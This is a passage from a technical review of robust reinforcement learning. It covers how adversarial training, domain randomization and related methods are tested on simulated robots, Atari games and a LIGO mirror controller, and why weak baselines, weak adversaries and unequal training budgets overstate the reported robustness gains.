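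They also tried a large language model as an adversary. At intervals, the program sent it the Ant's current observation and the last two rewards, and asked for a slightly altered observation. PPO's return fell further than it did under random noise between 0.2 and 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500 steps.

The language model may have found harmful combinations of readings, or it may simply have made larger changes than the prompt allowed, which would also lower the return. In the published example code, the prompt asks the model to keep its changes within a range, but the program uses the answer without checking that it did. The random noise is also an odd comparison, because noise between 0.2 and 0.8 acts like a large constant sensor error, averaging 0.5, with some noise added.

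### Changes to the image

Training against one kind of perturbation could also make a policy worse at handling another. The best-known evidence comes from policies that play video games from screen pixels. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary training with two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, that prepare the policy for worst-case changes in which each pixel shifts so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

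Korkmaz then altered the images in ways that don't depend on the policy: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a small rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a slight change of perspective. The measure of damage was

$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\min}},$$

which is 0 if the change does no harm and 1 if the policy falls to the game's minimum score.

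In the clearest result, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, made the adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. The change is at most 8% of the scale, and a person could still play without difficulty.

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies than adversarial training. The results from fixed settings on two games, *BankHeist* and *Pong*, are less one-sided. Six changes were tested on each game, and in ten of the 12 comparisons all three methods suffered damage of at least 0.88, so those changes were too strong to separate the methods. The other two comparisons involved blur, and SA-DDQN did better than ordinary training in both. In *BankHeist*, blur caused damage of 0.98 to the ordinary policy and 0.99 to RADIAL's, but no measurable harm to SA-DDQN's (0.003). In *Pong*, the damage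 was 1.00 for ordinary training, 0.90 for RADIAL and 0.81 for SA-DDQN.

Korkmaz explains the vulnerability in terms of spatial frequency, which describes how quickly an image changes from pixel to pixel. Worst-case attacks mostly add fine detail, while a change in brightness affects the whole image. Training that concentrates on fine detail may leave a policy more exposed to broad changes. SA-DDQN's good results with blur fit this explanation because blur removes fine detail, but RADIAL's failure on *BankHeist* does not fit.

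RARL's adversary doesn't change pixels, and the Hopper has no camera, so the study is a reason to test robots for such side effects but not evidence that RARL has them. For example, a RARL policy might react more strongly to small changes in joint angle because it was trained against pushes, which would make it more sensitive to sensor noise. Comparing it with an ordinary PPO policy under the same noise would show whether this happens.

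Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of image change in a robot task, though with a different kind of policy. They took π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands, and trained it further on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the strongest change in gravity but 33% under the strongest blur, although the blur changed the images by only 13%. A brightness change altered the images about seven times as much and barely reduced performance, so the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to how harmful it is. Performance here means how closely the simulated joints followed a recorded demonstration, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the battery ended up in the wrong place.

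The delay logged on the real robot was 83 milliseconds, and the command error was 0.02 radians. Both values fall at the second of this experiment's four test levels, so the tests include conditions milder and harsher than the robot's own. Most test ranges described so far have no hardware measurement for comparison.

### The gravitational-wave controller

These tests matter more when the controller has to run on an expensive machine. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to keep mirrors aligned at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana (*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*). LIGO detects gravitational waves, such as those from merging black holes, by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about four kilometres apart.

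The ground constantly shakes the mirrors, and the pressure of the laser light makes one of their motions unstable. Strong corrections keep the mirrors aligned but also pass sensor noise on to them at 10 to 30 hertz, where it can hide signals. The policy therefore has to correct movements below about 3 hertz and do as little as possible at higher frequencies.

Buchli and colleagues trained the control policy in a simulator fitted to measurements from the observatory. They used domain randomization rather than a learned adversary, redrawing the strength of the seismic noise and the frequency of the unstable motion for each episode of about 17 minutes. They had no mathematical guarantee that the trained policy was robust, so they ran a set of simulated tests before using it on the real mirrors.

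| Condition | In training | In the tests before use |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic noise (multiplier) | 1–5 | 1–10 |
| Frequency of the unstable motion | Within 20% of nominal | Within 20% of nominal |
| Frequencies of other motions | Fixed | Within 20% of nominal |
| Sudden steps and impulses | None | Up to 100 units |
| Short oscillating bursts | None | Up to 100 units, at 3–30 hertz |
| Delay | None | Up to 50 control steps |

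The noise test extends noise to twice its training maximum, while the last three rows introduce new kinds of perturbation. The bursts are the best motivated of these because Buchli and colleagues modelled them on disturbances that the observatory had recorded. A tester who has such records can choose new kinds of perturbation that are likely to occur.

The delay test goes far beyond what the observatory needs. Buchli and colleagues estimate the real delay at about 1 millisecond. The policy issues 256 commands per second, so a delay of 50 steps is about 195 milliseconds. The unstable motion repeats about 2.3 times per second, so a correction that arrives 195 milliseconds late is almost half a cycle out of step and would push the mirror in nearly the opposite direction from the one needed. The longest delays are useful for finding the point at which control fails, but it would be unreasonable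 to expect a policy to pass there.

Buchli and colleagues show only one result from these tests, the response to a burst whose frequency was close to that of the unstable motion. The policy reacted mildly, while a linear controller designed by numerical optimisation reacted very aggressively. Buchli and colleagues cite the built-in limit on the policy's commands as an advantage here. That limit comes from the network's design rather than from training on varied conditions.

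On the real mirrors, the policy reduced control noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than 30-fold. The average size of the alignment error rose from 11.3 to 33 units, or about 83 nanoradians, still well below the permitted 250. Over three sessions in 2024, versions of the policy controlled the mirrors for well over an hour in total, during normal seismic activity.

This is stronger evidence about deployment than any result from a simulated Hopper, because the real observatory differs from the simulator in ways that nobody chose. For example, the simulated noise followed a bell curve, which real ground motion doesn't always do, and the simulator was inaccurate below about 0.1 hertz. The policy worked despite these differences. But normal seismic activity doesn't test the policy against the rare disturbances that the simulated tests were meant to cover. LIGO's controllers also have to handle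 small earthquakes and gradual heating of the mirrors, which takes a few hours to settle. An hour or so of operation is little evidence that the policy can handle either, and a loss of control can take 30 to 90 minutes to repair.

The hardware runs also showed that, above about 5 hertz, the policy's output was less steady over time than the existing controller's. These short-lived variations were small compared with the overall noise reduction, but Buchli and colleagues warn that they could interfere with searches for signals if the detector becomes more sensitive. The checks described for the simulated tests were not designed to find this weakness, and a policy that remains stable under every tested disturbance can still have a fault in a property that nobody measured.

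### The humanoid tests

RobustRLlib's tests of a humanoid stay in simulation but take their ranges from OmniH2O, whose policies run on real robots. Chen and colleagues used a model of the Unitree G1, which receives 37 commands 50 times per second, and tested it in 31 conditions. Two are the nominal conditions on flat and rough ground, six lie inside the reference ranges, 18 at their edges and five beyond them:

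| Quantity | Reference range | Value beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction with the ground | 0.2–1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the body parts (multiplier) | 0.7–1.3 | 1.5 |
| Shift in the body's centre of mass | Up to 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Noise in the torques | Up to 10% | 20% |
| Delay in the commands | 20–60 ms | 80 ms |

This layout can separate two failures that an ordinary sweep tends to mix. A policy that does badly inside the training ranges has not learned its training conditions, so someone preparing a real robot would improve the training. They would instead widen the ranges for a policy that does well up to the edge but fails beyond it, because that policy has learned the conditions it was trained on.

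Chen and colleagues compared five methods built on PPO, with three seeds each and 128 episodes per condition. RARL was not among them. Three of the methods (domain randomization, a version of ATLA, and SPiDR) used randomized conditions in training, while plain PPO and RAMU used only the nominal task. SPiDR also avoids actions whose consequences differ widely between simulators with different parameters, because such actions may be unsafe.

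The performance score is the average return over the five conditions beyond the ranges. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the robot stayed up for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest performance scores kept it up in only about a quarter of these episodes. A policy can score well despite often failing under delays because only one of the five conditions is a delay. SPiDR had the highest survival rate under delays.

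The choice of measure also matters in a second task, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. In conditions beyond the reference ranges, domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. But in 84% of episodes SPiDR stayed within a limit on how much the arm strained against the ends of its joints' range, while domain randomization never did. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have no reason to prefer SPiDR, and might damage the real arm by choosing domain randomization.

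These tests can rule out a policy before it reaches a robot. A humanoid that falls in three quarters of simulated episodes with delays is not ready for hardware with similar delays. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a policy is ready, because the ranges come from another team's training pipeline rather than from measurements on the robot under test, and the published scores beyond those ranges come only from simulation. The drawer tests also move only one quantity at a time outside its range, so they do not measure performance when handle friction, cabinet mass and delay all exceed their ranges together.

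## Why narrow tests overstated the gains

A policy can beat a baseline under changed physics without being more robust, because it already performed better under the original physics. A weak baseline, extra training or a weak test adversary can also widen the gap.

### Starting point and fall

Suppose a baseline policy scores 5,000 in the nominal condition and 3,000 with a heavier torso, while an adversarially trained policy scores 5,600 and 3,600. The second policy scores 20% higher with the heavier torso, but both policies lost 2,000 points, and the second already had the same 600-point lead in the nominal condition.

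Write $B_0$ and $B_p$ for the baseline's return in the nominal condition and under perturbation $p$, and $R_0$ and $R_p$ for the other policy's returns. Then

$$R_p - B_p = (R_0 - B_0) + \big[(B_0 - B_p) - (R_0 - R_p)\big].$$

A policy's lead over another under the perturbation is its lead without the perturbation plus the difference between the two policies' drops in performance. In the example, the lead without the perturbation is 600, and both policies drop by the same amount.

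The formula counts a loss of 2,000 points equally for both policies. One might instead expect a heavier torso to reduce every policy's return by the same proportion. The baseline kept 60% of its return, so the second policy would have dropped to 3,360. It scored 3,600, which makes it slightly more robust by this standard. A tester with many seeds can avoid this choice by comparing policies with similar nominal returns, such as baseline and adversarial runs that all reached about 5,600. The tester should measure those returns again on new episodes, because selecting runs for high scores favours those that scored well by chance.

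The second policy's higher starting performance still makes it the better choice of the two. But better ordinary training might produce the same advantage with less effort, and a higher starting point gives no reason to expect a smaller drop in performance under the next perturbation.

Pinto and colleagues published enough numbers to calculate RARL's lead over the baseline before mass or friction changed, but not how much return it lost afterward. For the best policies, this initial lead was 351 points (about 7%) on the HalfCheetah and 436 points (about 8%) on the Walker. At any changed mass or friction where RARL's best HalfCheetah policy led by 351 points or less, it had lost at least as much return as the baseline. On the Hopper, RARL started 24 points behind, and on the pendulum both methods started with the maximum return of 1,000, so any lead these two RARL policies showed under changed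 mass came from losing less return than the baseline. The results under changed mass and friction appear only as graphs, which may not show the best policies, so the exact share of RARL's lead that came from its initial advantage is unknown for the other robots.

Looking only at how far a policy's score falls under attack leads to the opposite mistake. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes an example with attacks on a policy's observations. SA-Reg penalises a policy during training if small changes in its observations change its commands, and a new variant, RaC-SA, adjusts the weight of that penalty as training proceeds. On the Hopper, the strongest attack lowered the score of SA-Reg's policy by 2,427 points and that of RaC-SA's by only 1,202. But RaC-SA's policy scored 1,280 points lower without the attack, so it still scored 55 points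 lower under it.

### A lead that shrinks as conditions worsen

Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones at four levels of severity. The robust methods' average normalized score was 10.3 points higher at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. One normalized point equals about 33 points of return on the Hopper.

If the robust methods led because their scores fell less under perturbation, their lead should have grown as the perturbations became stronger. Instead, they lost 5.2 points more than the standard methods between the mildest and most severe levels. This doesn't mean that robust training made policies more fragile, because both groups could have lost the same share of their scores. For example, if the standard methods averaged 50 at the mildest level and the robust ones 60.3, and the most severe perturbations halved both scores, the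 lead would shrink from 10.3 points to about 5.2. But the result doesn't support the idea that robust training helps most when conditions are worst.

Part of the lead at the mildest level may also reflect better performance before any perturbation, since the comparison averages only perturbed conditions. Domain randomization had a further advantage at that level because, on the legged robots, its training range extended exactly to the mildest test values.

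The four levels are only a rough scale of severity. In one maze task, the third level multiplies motor strength by 1.4 and the fourth by 0.6, which are equally far from normal. The levels for altered commands in that task are different kinds of attack with no common measure of size. The halving of the lead is an average over these cases and may not hold for any particular robot.

### Paired and pooled gains

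Most robust methods add something to a standard learning algorithm, their *base*. For example, RARL can build on PPO, and domain randomization can build on SAC. If a robust method beats the average standard method, the gain may come from the addition or from the base.

Chen and colleagues separate these by reporting two gains. For the *paired gain*, they subtract the score of each method's own base under the same conditions, then average the differences within a family of methods. For the *pooled gain*, they subtract the average score of all six standard methods from the family's average. When the same methods enter both calculations,

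$$\text{pooled gain} = \text{paired gain} + (\text{average of the bases} - \text{average of all standard methods}).$$

The table gives both gains in normalized points, with 95% intervals.

| Family | Paired gain | Pooled gain | Methods in the paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, perturbing the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | 2 |
| Online, changing how the policy learns | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | 3 |
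| Offline, changing how the policy learns | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | 1 |
| Offline, changing the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | 1 |
| Offline, using generative models | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | 3 |

The methods in the last row learn to generate plausible future motions of the robot and use them in training. They have the highest pooled gain of any family, 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm. They gained only 2.5 points over IQL itself, and the interval includes zero. About three quarters of their apparent gain therefore came from IQL.

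The pooled gain can also reflect differences in task difficulty, because Chen and colleagues tested the four offline and two online standard methods on partly different tasks. For example, only the online methods drove the racing car, and only the offline ones landed a spacecraft. The paired gain avoids this problem because it compares two methods on the same tasks.

RARL belongs to the family in the first row, together with domain randomization. Their average paired gain of 6.6 points is the most favourable controlled result in the benchmark for methods of this kind, but RARL's contribution can't be determined from it. The benchmark has no plain TRPO to compare with the TRPO version of RARL, so the average must combine RARL with PPO and domain randomization with SAC. The average would also be 6.6 if domain randomization gained 13.2 points and RARL gained nothing. Such an uneven split is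 possible because, on the legged robots, domain randomization had trained on the same quantities that the tests changed.

The intervals reflect variation between training runs, since Chen and colleagues calculated them by resampling the five seeds of each method while keeping the methods and tasks fixed. An interval of 3.8 to 9.6 is good evidence that these two methods gained something on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about a third method or a new robot.

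### Unequal training budgets

A paired comparison can still be unfair if one method trains for longer. ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA train a policy against an adversary that alters its observations. Both trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, the method they build on, trained for 2 million. ATLA and ATLA-SA are two of the three methods behind the paired gain of 5.5 points, so the extra training may explain part of that gain.

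Chen and colleagues point out that the original ATLA paper compared ATLA with PPO using the same unequal training budgets. Their comparison is therefore consistent with the earlier one, but it has the same problem. Training PPO for 5 million steps as well would show how much the budget matters. Chen and colleagues found that PPO still improved noticeably between 1 and 2 million steps, so it could plausibly improve further after 2 million.

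The comparison behind the 6.6 points is better matched. RARL and PPO each had a budget of 2 million steps, and domain randomization and SAC each had 1 million.

Matching budgets also requires choosing what to count. On the Walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours and 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours, so PPO had twice the experience but half the computing time. For adversarial methods, evaluators must also decide whether to count the adversary's training. In their humanoid experiments, Chen and colleagues counted the training of both the policy and the adversary towards ATLA's total, which left fewer steps for the policy.

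It is unclear whether RARL's protagonist received more training than the baseline in the original comparison. On most tasks, both ran for the same number of iterations, but one RARL iteration can contain several protagonist updates, and Pinto and colleagues do not say how many. If the protagonist made several updates per iteration and the baseline made one, the protagonist had more training.

Equal training budgets can also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. In *RRLS*, all five methods were based on TD3 and trained for 5 million steps. On the Walker, TD3 and domain randomization improved quickly at first, while RARL levelled off only towards the end, so stopping at 2 million steps would have made RARL look worse. Learning curves are therefore more useful than a comparison at a single matched budget, because they show whether each method was still improving when training stopped.

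### RARL against PPO on a cart and pole

Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, compared RARL with two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, and with RAP, the population method of Vinitsky and colleagues. The task was a simple one, keeping a pole upright on a cart that moves along a rail.

The four methods performed about equally well with no disturbance, so differences under disturbance mostly reflect how much performance each one lost. This makes the comparison cleaner than most of those in RARL.

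Glossop disturbed the system by tapping the top of the pole, adding force to the cart's motor command, or altering the readings of position and speed. Each of these disturbances took five forms: random noise, a sustained step, a short impulse, and two repeating waves. Each result is an average over 25 runs from the same starting position.

| Disturbance | Taps on the pole | Changed commands | Changed observations |
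|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | All similar, PPO slightly ahead | RARL best | PPO best |
| Sustained step | No clear winner, PPO slightly ahead | PPO best | PPO best |
| Short impulse | PPO best | PPO and SAC withstood more than RARL and RAP | No effect on any method |
| Sawtooth wave | RARL best at low strength | PPO best | All failed quickly |

The second repeating wave, a triangular one, gave much the same ranking as the sawtooth. Glossop concluded that PPO was the most robust overall, followed by RARL and SAC, while RAP was often less stable than either. The taps on the pole test RARL most directly, because the method was designed to withstand forces on the body. Even with these taps, RARL led only under a weak sawtooth wave.

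Glossop's scores can be misleading because each run's total was divided by the number of steps before it ended. A policy that holds the pole almost perfectly for 20 steps and then drops it can have a better average per step than one that wobbles but keeps it up for all 250. Glossop noticed that SAC scored higher than the other methods under some strong step disturbances because it failed quickly. In one such test, PPO kept the pole upright and SAC did not. Reporting how often each policy survived all 250 steps would have avoided the problem.

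This score makes SAC's rank unreliable but is unlikely to explain PPO's success, since PPO also kept the pole up under stronger step disturbances. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only one easy task. Glossop also chose the disturbance strengths by hand to separate the methods, and does not say whether RARL's force cap suited this task. The results are good evidence that RARL does not always beat PPO, but weak evidence about legged robots.

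Glossop also trained PPO and RAP with random noise to see whether practice with disturbances helped, but both methods generally did best after training without noise. PPO trained with taps as the noise did worse after 2 million steps than after 1 million. Longer training therefore does not always help, which is a reason to measure its effect instead of assuming that it favoured the method with more steps.

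### Gains that survive a matched comparison

Some robust methods still outperform a baseline with the same base algorithm and amount of training. The clearest result for RARL comes from the Ant in *RRLS*, where it beat TD3 by 1,084 points in the worst case (roughly three standard errors) and by 2,051 on average (roughly four). *RRLS* does not report unperturbed returns, so part of the gain could reflect better performance even without perturbations. On three of the other four robots, RARL's average was lower than TD3's.

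Mankowitz and colleagues provide better evidence of a smaller fall in performance, although their method has no learned disturbance adversary. Their robust policies were competitive with the standard ones on the nominal body, so better initial performance can't explain much of their lead on the changed bodies. The amount of training can't explain much of it either, since extra episodes did not help the standard policies.

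RaC-SA's result on the HalfCheetah is similar. Its policy and SA-Reg's used the same network and 2 million training steps. Without an attack, RaC-SA's return was only 80 points higher, but under the strongest attack it was 1,006 points higher (4,802 against 3,796). Over 90% of that lead came from RaC-SA's return falling less under attack. However, this test measured robustness to altered observations, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform with a heavier torso.

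### Which causes of overstatement are best documented

**Weak adversaries** are the best-supported explanation for the overstated gains. When researchers kept a trained policy fixed and changed only the adversary, the policy's return collapsed. Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs, while Andam and colleagues trained thousands of new attackers. Most of this evidence concerns attacks on observations. No one has published a search as large as Andam and colleagues' for forces on a robot's body, so it is unclear how much the scores of RARL and its successors would fall against better adversaries.

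**Weak baselines** are the next reason, and the evidence comes from several independent groups. It includes the paired gains, Glossop's results, and Eysenbach and Levine's finding that plain maximum-entropy training did about as well as recent adversarial methods, and sometimes better, on tests proposed in the papers that introduced those methods. A missing baseline can have a similar effect. In the RACER experiments, Wu and colleagues attacked RARL's policies but not SAC's. On three of the four tasks, RARL's return under attack was within seven points of SAC's return without one. If the same attack would have lowered SAC's return by only a few points, RARL's training added nothing on those tasks.

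Poor settings can also turn a strong method into a weak baseline. In Vinitsky and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, a badly chosen friction range weakened domain randomization.

The evidence that tests resembling training inflate gains is convincing but more mixed. Mankowitz and colleagues' robust policies performed better when one training value was moved closer to the test bodies. In Packer and colleagues' study, EPOpt with PPO led plain PPO by 14.6 percentage points on familiar ranges and by 10.9 on the extrapolation score, so most of the lead remained. For RARL, the main evidence is that the Hopper's adversary learned to imitate low friction, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to RARL's lead in the friction sweep.

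Averaging over near-duplicate conditions clearly distorted one influential result, in which eight Hopper tests behaved like two. The published returns for each test are enough to show this. But it is a single well-documented case, and few other papers publish enough detail to check for the same problem.

**Choosing settings by their test results** is common, but researchers have rarely measured its effect. Results for RaC-SA allow a rough estimate for one robot, the HalfCheetah. RaC-SA has a tolerance, the share of its return that a policy may lose under attack before training increases the penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50% under one kind of attack, and its main results use the best one for each robot, which was 50% for the HalfCheetah. With 20%, the setting the paper found most consistent across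 robots, RaC-SA's lead over SA-Reg on the HalfCheetah under this attack falls from 1,006 points to 639. More than a third of the lead therefore depended on choosing the tolerance for that robot. This estimate is probably too high, because SA-Reg's settings were also the ones that did best under attack. On the Walker, the same change reduces the lead only from 4,056 points to 3,761.
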